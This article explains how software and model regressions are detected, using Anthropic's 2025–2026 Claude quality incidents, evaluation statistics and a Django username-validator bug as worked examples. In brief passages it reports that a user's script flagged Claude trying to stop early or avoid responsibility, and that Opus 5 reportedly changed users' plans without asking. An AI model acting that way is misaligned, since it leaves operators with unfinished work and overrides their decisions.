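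Anthropic restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but restored the earlier code there too, as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had. The switch protects Claude from the faulty operation even if the compiler's developers take longer to repair it.

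### Complaints without conversations

The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change because it had seemed routine.

Engineers also had trouble getting the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Looser controls might have shortened the search, but they would also have given less protection to the users whose complaints Anthropic was investigating, and many of those users would object.

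Users can get around this limit by submitting a conversation themselves, with the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps. Even one thumbs-down can lead an engineer to a faulty answer. OpenAI used thumbs data differently, as a reward in training, where it helped to mislead the company. Voluntary reports still favour faults that people notice. Users easily notice a stray Thai word, but they may blame a slightly worse plan on the difficulty of the task.

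### Checks for symptoms and checks for causes

Anthropic announced three kinds of checks after the incident. They would have done better against some of these bugs than others:

| Check | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Faulty top-k operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for unexpected characters before a release | No | Yes, if the output contains foreign characters | Only if a stray character replaces the missing token |
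| Evaluations that separate working from broken software | Only if the questions go through the router | Probably | Yes, at the batch sizes that trigger it |
| Continuous evaluation on production systems | Yes, if enough requests go astray | Probably, if it happens often | Perhaps, without showing the cause |

The test for unexpected characters detects a symptom, so it can catch that symptom even when it comes from a cause nobody has thought of. The test is easy to run and its results are clear, since an answer to a plain English question should not contain Thai. But it would miss syntax errors made of ordinary characters, which the same bug also produced.

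Anthropic has not published the contents of its more sensitive evaluations, but other researchers have described ways to build them. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) give two versions of a model the same questions and look only at those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no worse, about half of these changes should be improvements. In one test, a setting that stores a model's working memory less precisely lowered its score by 0.29 percentage points on 20,282 questions. About 850 answers changed between right and wrong, and some 60 more got worse than got better. An imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

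This makes it possible to detect a fall of about 0.3 points with far fewer than 125,000 questions per version. But harmless changes also alter answers. When the researchers reran a smaller model or moved it to different hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The more answers change in this way, the more questions the test needs. The researchers recommend dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these lengthen the test without helping to detect a decline.

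Engineers can't locate a fault from a lower score alone. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. The most common symptom was a lower benchmark score, but the causes were spread across the serving program, the model's implementation, the low-level code for the chips and numerical precision. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

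Their tool, Ekka, runs the same prompts through the suspect program and a slower one that engineers trust, then compares the intermediate results. Small differences are normal because of rounding, so it calculates an error ratio for each component:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the suspect program's result, $X_R$ is the trusted program's result at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the trusted program's result at full precision. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the suspect program's error is about as large as ordinary rounding would produce. Ekka looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real errors, it found the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time.

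Anthropic's engineers used a simpler comparison when they showed that their top-k code worked on an ordinary processor but not on a TPU. They could turn that comparison into a lasting check for the cause by giving both processors the same probabilities at many batch sizes and failing the software if the top token ever differs. A failure would point directly to the faulty operation, but the check would not test the router or the rest of the software. The check would also have to run under the same conditions as the live service, because Anthropic's bug sometimes changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Recording intermediate results as the program runs, as Ekka does, might also change it.

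Continuous evaluation on production systems covers more of the software, including the router. Outsiders can also monitor these systems. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking one service costs about 14 cents a year, and in laboratory tests the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. But it cannot show whether a change has made the answers worse. Those tests also used only ten replies from each version, and if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, there is a 92% chance that none of the ten will be.

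Anthropic's continuous evaluations face the same dilution, and its evaluations missed another decline in Claude Code in spring 2026. Grouping scores by server type would help detect a fault like the first bug. In the invented example, ordinary servers would score 80% and long-context servers 40% on short requests, but somebody would have to think to make that comparison.

Now that the cause is known, a simpler check would be for the router to count the short requests it sends to long-context servers, though Anthropic did not list this among its changes. If that count should be zero, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would produce 8,000 violations per million requests, however well Claude answered them.

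## Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 and the evaluations that missed it

In spring 2026 users complained again that Claude had got worse, this time at programming in Claude Code. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the models and the serving software were working as before. The faults were in the agent harness, whereas the infrastructure bugs of the previous August had been in the serving software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes the company made between 4 March and 16 April. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad but erratic decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of Claude Code reproduced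 the problems.

### Less thinking by default

Claude Code has an *effort* setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had been much faster than high, with slightly worse results on most tasks.

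The evaluations had therefore detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. But an evaluation can't measure how much longer an operator would wait for a better answer. An operator who wants a small change to a web page may prefer speed, while one who leaves an agent to work on a compiler for half an hour hardly notices a pause, and an early mistake can ruin the whole run.

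A small average loss can also hide a large loss for some users, as with the misrouted requests of August 2025. If lower effort does harm only on hard tasks, a user who does only hard tasks loses far more than the average suggests. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model on two small tasks at low, medium and high effort, three times each. Every run got full marks, and only the time changed. Tests made up of such tasks would miss even the average loss.

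Anthropic announced the new default of medium effort in a dialog box and later added notices and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. This is weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave defaults alone. One developer who replied to Cherny had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and estimated losing about a day's work. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April after more complaints, and Opus 4.7 later got an even higher default. Nobody knows whether most users wanted higher effort or only those who wrote in. Saxton also quotes a later post in which Anthropic warns that too much effort can make answers worse.

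### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The second change, on 26 March, contained an ordinary programming mistake. A language model retains no information between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's reasoning about earlier steps. The service keeps the processed text in a *cache* for a while to avoid processing it again. The cache expires after a session has been idle for an hour, so the next request is slow and uses more of the user's allowance. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where that one request uses up a significant part of the allowance.

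Anthropic meant to shrink this first request by leaving out all the old reasoning except the latest block, and then to include the full reasoning history again in later requests. The bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every turn until the session ended.

Suppose an agent completes ten steps, the user goes to lunch, and the agent then completes three more. At step 14 it should have at least its reasoning from steps 11 to 13, but with the bug it had only that from step 13. It still had a record of its earlier actions, but not the reasons for them. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current job. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the text that the cache was supposed to match, so the service had to process that text again. Anthropic believes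 this is why users separately complained that their allowances ran out too fast, even though the change was meant to make them last longer.

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by staff. Anthropic hasn't published those tests, but a reasonable one could have passed because the first request after the pause was correct. To catch the bug, a test had to move the clock forward by an hour and inspect the second and third requests as well, which it could do without running a language model. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session and finishes it within an hour would never trigger the bug, however many tasks it included.

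Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. One, on how the servers queue messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed the bug even when they tested public builds. Anthropic doesn't say whether the display change also protected some customers. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

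Sessions that have been idle for an hour are normal for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he types more prompts into old sessions than into new ones. The intended design is also open to objection, because even a correct version would have discarded reasoning to save time and money, and some users who return to a long session would rather wait than lose it. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Anthropic cared about its costs and used speed as an excuse.

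After finding the bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer again on the pull requests that had introduced it. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that better models may catch faults that earlier reviews missed. But the test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew which pull requests and repositories to examine. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sound pull requests Opus 4.7 would have flagged, and without that figure we can't judge how useful its reviews are. Opus 4.7 came out six days after the bug was fixed, so customers could not have used it to prevent this one.

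### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line to users with the new model on 16 April.

Staff had probably been working with these limits for some time. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source on 31 March. Medina, in *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, found the same word limits in the internal builds, where they cut the model's output by about 1.2%. Staff missed the caching bug partly because their version differed from the public one, but they had the harmful word limits before the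 public did and still didn't notice the problem.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called *ablation*, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. Removing one line at a time is useful because a helpful line can otherwise hide the damage from a harmful one. It also measures each line's effect with the rest of the prompt in place, which mattered here because Anthropic says the limit did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. But if two lines both make the model too brief, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the method can miss the problem.

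Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation showed the drop, how many tasks it had, or whether 3% means percentage points. It also doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and running more makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The drop appeared with both models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Removing the line also gave up little if the line shortened the output by only about 1%.

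InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after the removal, and who got better results by counteracting them. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits, so Anthropic may well have removed the limits and left other lines with a similar effect.

### How many tasks a small drop requires

Weeks of testing can miss a drop of this size even when the tests cover the right behaviour. Suppose the old version of a program succeeds on 80% of tasks and the new version on 77%. A team wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting this drop (the test's *power*).

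To keep false alarms at 5%, the team has to ignore any measured difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To get past that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. If each version gets its own independent set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

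With 500 tasks per version, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the team would detect the drop only about 21% of the time.

The team can do better by giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at those where the results differ, as Kübler and colleagues did. This removes the noise from one version happening to get harder tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for this design, and the table applies it to the same 3-point drop.

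| Design | Tasks that get worse | Tasks that get better | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | – | – | about 2,940 per version |
| Same tasks, results differ often | 10% | 7% | about 1,470 |
| Same tasks, results differ rarely | 4% | 1% | about 430 |

Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the shared design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. Some benchmarks are still too small to support the rankings people read from them. On one with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect at the same standard of 5% significance and 80% power.

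Many suites are far smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates what a comparison on 60 shared tasks can detect. Even if every changed result goes in the same direction, an exact test needs at least six changed results to detect a difference, because five could too easily happen by chance. A change that affects 5% of tasks will alter three results out of 60 on average, so the test would detect it only about 7.9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

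Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the model's variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which collecting more responses reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. The machines also have to stay the same. Anthropic describes a coding task in which a tight memory limit stopped some runs while the agent was still installing software, before it had started writing its solution.

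A report of "no regressions" can therefore mean that nothing got worse or that the test was too small to detect a decline. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, separates these cases by allowing three verdicts. The agent fails if its performance drops by a statistically significant amount that is large enough to matter. If there is no significant drop, it passes only if the test had enough statistical power, and otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". Anthropic hasn't published the size of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which verdict applies to those weeks of testing.

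### The users' own measurements

Users had meanwhile collected evidence of their own. In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub with an analysis of 6,852 session files. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. He posted the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), and noted that Claude had written it from his data. It covers 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April:

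| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures describe how the agent worked, so they can reveal carelessness that a test of the finished program would miss. They also need no grader or correct answer. Interruptions are especially close to what operators care about, since each one means somebody saw a mistake and had to step in.

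InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit much less well. Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March and the length limit on 16 April, after all three periods in the table. Only the lower effort setting can have contributed to these figures, and most of the decline in reading came before it. The agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit by the week of 16 February. The caching bug may have contributed to a later rise in interruptions, which reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the nine days from 24 March.

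Vanik's report attributes the decline to reduced thinking and links it to an update that hid the model's thinking from users. Cherny replied that this update changed only the display. The report's own estimates support him on this point, since they show thinking already down by 67% in late February, before the hiding began. Cherny also mentioned that Opus 4.6 arrived on 9 February with a mode in which the model decides how long to think. Anthropic's April account doesn't list this mode among the causes, so the February decline in the audit still has no agreed explanation.

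Some of the reported decline may come from changes in Vanik's own work. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, on ten projects. The first period contains about 1,200 edits and the last about 15,000. The report also emphasizes that a script flagged Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before. He wrote the script in response to those failures, and the report doesn't show that it was running earlier.

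The audit was right that something was wrong, but it can't show how much of the decline came from Anthropic's changes. Anthropic says it found and fixed the problems thanks to people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Some of them had already lost patience. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and a technology executive interviewed by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

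### New rules for releases

Anthropic announced these changes to how it tests and releases Claude Code:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build.
- Its code reviewer will get access to additional repositories, and customers will get the improved version.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
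- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and a change meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will get a broader set of evaluations, a *soak period*, in which a version runs for a while before its wider release, and a *gradual rollout*, in which a few users get it first.

The rule on prompt changes directly addresses the length limit, if the evaluations are large enough. The rule on public builds would have helped less than it seems, because one of the two experiments hid the caching bug in public builds too, and staff didn't notice the length limit in their own builds.

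A gradual rollout makes up for the small size of most evaluations. Three thousand tasks per version is a lot for an evaluation, but a popular product has that many sessions in a short time. Live sessions have no answer key, so the company has to compare something else, such as how often users interrupt the agent. The soak period must also be long enough for users to leave a session and return to it, or it will miss a fault that appears only after an idle hour. The last rule depends on someone recognising that a change might make Claude less capable, and Anthropic regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement.

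### Complaints after April

As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have published another account of a similar decline. This is only mild evidence that the rules work, because both earlier declines lasted for weeks before the company explained them.

Outsiders have tried to detect declines themselves. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a daily test that runs SWE-bench Pro tasks directly in Claude Code, so it covers the agent harness as well as the model. Small samples limit what it can detect. A 55% pass rate has a margin of error of about 14 points after 50 tasks and 2.6 points after 1,400. The length limit was in place for four days, so a tracker running 50 tasks a day would have had only 200 results from that period, too few to reveal a 3-point drop.

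In June, Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reported that Claude Code's pass rate had fallen from a baseline of about 65% to 52%, and called the drop statistically significant. But anyone who applies a 5% threshold every day for 95 days should expect about five false alarms. Brown also sells access to competing models, which gives him a reason to publicise a decline.

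Later complaints were mostly about new models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced leading scores on tests of coding and office work. Within a week, according to Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), users were complaining that the model buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after 60 days.

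In *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, Mun logadan (2026) accepts that the model is more capable than Opus 4.8 but says that it makes assumptions without checking and changes the user's plans without asking. The post's explanation, which it labels as speculation, is that a good benchmark task contains everything needed to solve it, so a model gains nothing by asking a question and does well by guessing boldly. Real requests leave things out, and many operators would rather answer a question than undo a wrong guess. If this is right, Anthropic's broader evaluations would detect the problem only by including tasks that leave out a necessary detail and give credit for asking about it.

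## From a bug report to a lasting test: a username with a trailing newline

Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to track down a bug that appeared only after an idle hour. The whole path from a report to a permanent test is easier to follow with a much smaller defect in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django includes two username *validators*, pieces of code that accept or reject a name. Both allow digits, underscores and the symbols `@`, `.`, `+` and `-`, but one allows only unaccented letters, while the other allows letters from any alphabet. In 2019 Grosse reported, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that both validators accepted a name that ended in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text.

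Programmers write the newline character as `\n`. A database will usually treat "joe" and "joe\n" as different names, so a site could end up with two accounts whose names look the same on a screen. SWE-bench Verified includes this bug, and its fix appears to be the one that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced from a task number.

### What the dollar sign matches

Each validator compared the name with the *regular expression* `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a compact pattern for text. The `^` stands for the start of the text. The square brackets list the allowed characters, with `\w` covering letters, digits and the underscore, and the `+` after the brackets means "one or more". According to the manual page for Python's *re* module, the final `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a newline at the end, though many programmers think it matches only at the end.

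With "joe\n", the brackets match "joe" and the `$` matches just before the newline, which leaves the newline itself unmatched. Django runs the pattern with Python's `search` function, which doesn't require a match to reach the last character, so the validator accepts the name.

In Python, `\Z` matches only at the end of the string, and both validators in Django now use `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The same change would not work in every language. CPython's *Support \z as a synonym for \Z in regular expressions*, a change to the standard version of Python, explains that `\Z` allows a final newline in other systems, and that most use a lower-case `\z` for the true end.

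Phabricator, a set of tools for software teams written in PHP, once let people register "username\n" for the same reason. *Use "\z" instead of "$" to anchor validating regular expressions* records that its developers chose the lower-case `\z`. A PHP team that copied Django's upper-case `\Z` would still have the bug.

### Nine steps from the report to the test

1. Reproduce the report. A short script can pass "joe\n" to the validator and show that it raises no error. Trying the same thing in a web page might show nothing wrong. Django's *Prevented newlines from being accepted in some validators*, a security fix from 2015, notes that several form fields strip the input before they validate it.

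2. Shrink the input. Suppose the report had contained a long name such as "maria.lopez+test\n". The developer deletes characters for as long as the validator still wrongly accepts what remains, and ends up with "a\n". Without the "a", only a newline is left, and the validator correctly rejects it because the pattern needs at least one allowed character. Without the newline, the name is valid. So the bug needs both. Django's validator for slugs (the readable part of a web address) had the same fault before 2015, even though a test already gave it a newline on its own. The patch from Django added a test with text in front of the newline.

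3. Explain the mechanism and use it to predict other results. If the `$` is to blame, the other username validator should accept "a\n" too, and both should reject "a\n\n", because the first newline is not the final one. They should also reject "a" followed by a space. If the validators simply ignored blank characters at the end, they would accept all of these. Trying them takes a minute and can prove the explanation wrong.

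4. Write the test and see it fail for the right reason. The test gives the bad name to the validator and requires an error. On the old code, it should fail because the validator raised no error. A misspelled import would also make the test fail, but that says nothing about newlines. Other slips produce a test that passes on the faulty code. The name "trailing newline\n" contains a space, so the old validator rejects it anyway. In Python, `r"joe\n"` contains a backslash and the letter n instead of a newline, and the old validator rejects that too. Running the test before the fix exposes both mistakes.

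5. Fix the cause. Grosse suggested replacing both ends of the pattern, with `\A` for the start and `\Z` for the end. A reviewer then pointed out that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The developer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave the same way in these validators, kept the `^` and changed only the end.

6. Run the new test together with the old ones. An old test that now fails may have found a fault in the fix, or its expected result may have been wrong. The 2015 fix also made Django's integer validator stricter. An old test expected it to accept −42.5, and the developers changed that test to expect an error.

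7. Search for siblings, meaning other places with the same mistake. Phabricator's developer searched the whole codebase for calls to PHP's two main pattern-matching functions and fixed those where a newline seemed likely to matter.

8. Undo the fix to prove that the test can fail. The developer puts the `$` back in a copy of the program, one validator at a time, and reruns the tests. A deliberate fault like this is a *planted change*, also called a mutation.

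9. Confirm that the test runs automatically. Test programs often find tests by their names, so a test with the wrong name may never run. Django avoids this risk by keeping the bad names in lists inside existing tests. A developer can also submit the planted change to the project's automatic checks and see whether they turn red.

A second planted change reveals a gap in Django's tests. Python has an optional multiline mode in which `^` also matches after every newline. Turning it on for these validators would make them accept "\njoe". All the username tests would still pass, because Django's *test_validators.py*, from version 6.0.3, tests one name with a trailing newline for each validator but none with a leading newline. The reviewer's question in step 5 was answered, but no lasting check covers it. Adding a name with a leading newline to each list would close the gap, though nobody has an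 obvious reason to turn that mode on.

### Fixes that miss part of the problem

Django had already fixed the same mistake in other validators when Grosse reported the username bug. The 2015 fix was meant to prevent *header injection*, in which an attacker puts a newline into a value such as an email address so that the text after it becomes an extra header line in a message. Django's own code for sending mail and web responses rejected such newlines, but sites that built their own headers could be vulnerable. The developers fixed the validators for email addresses, URLs, slugs, IPv4 addresses, integers and lists of integers, and added newline tests for all of them.

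The security fix did not change the username pattern. A year earlier, jorgecarleitao (2014) had pointed out on Django's bug tracker, in *class AbstractUser*, that this pattern, including the `$`, appeared in two places in the code. Paroz (2016) then gave usernames their own validators in *Created auth-specific username validators*. These still had the `$` when Grosse found it almost four years after the security fix.

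Another related fault lasted until December 2021. Django also uses regular expressions to match web addresses to pages, and `$` allowed a trailing newline there too. That could let a visitor get around access rules enforced by another server in front of Django. Django's *Fixed potential bypass of an upstream access control based on URL paths* lists Sjoerd Job Postmus, who had reported the validator fault in 2015, as one of two people who reported this one. A text search for `$` in 2015 would have found the username patterns, but somebody would also have had to read a great many harmless lines.

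Faulty and incomplete fixes are common in other software too. Yin and colleagues studied fixes for bugs in released versions of four large operating systems in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were wrong and affected users. The share was 39% for bugs in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These figures are old, and an operating system is harder to fix than a username pattern.

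In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far*, Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's security research team, examined 18 security holes that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2022 before a fix was available. At least nine were variants of holes that developers had already patched, and she concluded that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. These figures can't be applied to all security patches, because attackers look for new holes near old ones. For patches written by language models, the closest figures come from the audits of SWE-bench, which rejected about a third of the patches that had passed their tests.

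These studies count different things, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. They justify spending time on steps 6 and 7, because a fix that handles the reported input can break something else or leave the same fault in another file.

### How wide the check should be

The narrowest check for this bug tests only the reported input. Django's is slightly wider, because it tests both username validators. A class-wide check would test every validator for single-line values, adding each of several line endings to a valid value and requiring an error every time. Another kind of check, a *source rule*, is a program that reads the code and flags any `$` in a validator's pattern, without running the validators.

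The table compares how these checks would respond to five changes.

| Change to the program | Reported input, one validator | Class-wide check | Rule against `$` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$` returns in the tested validator | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `$` returns in another validator | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A new validator uses `$` | Missed | Caught if someone adds the validator to the check | Caught |
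| A validator accepts newlines for a different reason | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A correct repair keeps the `$` | Accepted | Accepted | Wrongly rejected |

The case in the fourth row occurred in Django's URL validator in 2021. After an update, Python removed newlines and tabs from URLs when splitting them into parts. If a URL failed the pattern, the validator rebuilt it from its parts, without the newline, and tried again. The pattern already ended in `\Z`, so a rule against `$` would not have caught this defect. The newline tests from 2015 fail in this situation because they check whether the validator rejects the URL, whatever the cause. Django then added tests for tabs, carriage returns (another line-ending character), and unwanted characters in the middle of a URL.

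Most of the extra cases in a class-wide check would have passed even before the username fix. The old pattern already rejected "joe" followed by a carriage return, since `$` makes an exception only for a newline. Such cases protect against causes nobody has found yet, as the URL validator shows. But someone has to decide which validators belong to the class, because a postal address validator, for example, may need to accept several lines.

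The last row of the table uses `fullmatch`, a function that accepts a text only if the pattern matches all of it. With `fullmatch`, the old username pattern rejects "joe\n" because the newline is left over. This repair is correct, since it accepts the same names as the version with `\Z`, but the source rule would reject it for containing a `$`. Django fixed its matching of web addresses this way in 2021. Site developers write those patterns, so Django could not simply replace every `$`, and it used `fullmatch` for patterns that end in one. A validator could use the same method, although that code is not a validator.

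A simple source rule that rejects any pattern containing `$` would also reject the email validator that Django repaired in 2015. Email addresses may contain dollar signs, so the pattern includes `$` in a square-bracketed list of allowed characters, where it is an ordinary character. Checking only the last character of each pattern would avoid this false alarm, but it would have missed the original fault in the same validator, because that pattern ended in a closing parenthesis. A reliable rule would have to distinguish `$` used as an anchor from `$` used as an ordinary character. Even then, it would enforce one way of writing the repair, as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench do.

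Using `fullmatch` everywhere would be risky too. In *Functionality change in 3.2.10 for re_path()*, Pkt complained that the 2021 security fix had broken a working site. The site used the pattern `validate$` to catch any address that ended in "validate". With `fullmatch`, the pattern no longer matched an address with anything before that word, and visitors got a "page not found" error. The maintainers closed the complaint as invalid. The username pattern would not have this problem because it begins with `^`, so it already has to match from the start.

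For the username bug, a class-wide test is the best of the three because it covers the siblings and lets developers choose how to repair them. A source rule can still be useful as a warning that developers may overrule, especially in a project where people keep adding new patterns.

### Regression tests written by AI agents

A coding agent can write both the fix and the regression test, but the same misunderstanding may then affect both. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails on an empty list. An agent that overlooks the empty list may repair the function for other lists, test it with one of those, and conclude that the bug is gone. More tests from the same agent may not help, because they can miss the same case.

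Their system, published in September 2026, therefore uses two agents. The first reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any fix. The system checks that the test runs properly and fails on the faulty code, allowing up to five attempts. A second agent then repairs the code but cannot change the test.

To find out how often such tests fail for the right reason, the researchers also ran each one on the original human fix and counted only fail-to-pass tests as successes. On SWE-bench Verified, the results varied greatly by model:

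| Model that wrote the test | Fails before the fix and passes after it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after training for this job | 62.2% |
| Codex 5.3 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before that training | 22.2% |

The remaining percentages combine tests that never failed properly on the faulty code with tests that failed for the wrong reason and still failed after the fix. The figures don't show how many there were of each. The Qwen model's training tasks were all in Python, and the trained model's results in other languages ranged from 66.7% for Rust to 2.4% for Java.

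A wrong test can be worse than no test, because it can lead an agent to break a correct patch. The untrained Qwen model resolved 61.2% of the tasks without a test, but only 57.3% when it revised its patches to satisfy tests it had written itself. It resolved 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol and 69.4% with one of the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests.

According to the instructions for the test-writing agent, a failure on the faulty code "proves only that the buggy checkout disagrees with your assertion". The agent must therefore record what evidence supports the expected result, which other readings of the issue it considered, and which details it deliberately left unchecked. Reviewers of any regression test could usefully ask for the same information. For the username test, the evidence is Django's own error message, which lists the allowed characters and doesn't include a newline.

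Even when a test fails before the original fix and passes afterward, it has been checked against only one correct patch. In SWEPatchTest, the October 2026 benchmark by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests distinguished the faulty code from the original fix on 59.3% of the tasks but judged every patch correctly on only 9.2%. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the first measure (68.2%) but lower on the second (7.1%). A team that chose a test-writing model by the first measure alone could easily pick the wrong one.

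These results make agents look worse than they would in everyday work. The researchers removed tasks where every trial agent could reproduce the bug, which probably explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 87.8% to 59.3%. The second measure is also strict, since an average task has about 133 patches and one wrong verdict fails the whole task. A team checking a single patch needs only one correct verdict. Even so, tests that reject half of the correct patches, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, would be a serious nuisance in a permanent suite.

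An example from the database Redis suggests that tests can avoid such rejections by checking what the program does. Redis could write a number in scientific notation where another of its commands expected ordinary digits, and two correct patches fixed this in different files. Lu and colleagues point out that a test which runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, while one that requires a call to a particular function could reject either. The rule against `$` has the same weakness as the test that requires a particular call, because it checks how the developer made the repair.

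Before keeping a test written by an agent, a developer can run it against more than one patch. For the username bug, the test should fail on the old code and on a patch that repairs only one of the two validators. It should pass on the official fix and on a repair that uses `fullmatch`. The two extra patches take a few minutes to write, and they show whether the test is too narrow or too strict.

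### Defects that do not need a permanent test

Django's check for the username bug consists of two short strings in existing lists, and it runs in a tiny fraction of a second. A test this small and fast is worth adding for almost any defect. Other tests take more time and effort to run and maintain, and a team has to weigh that against the damage they are likely to prevent.

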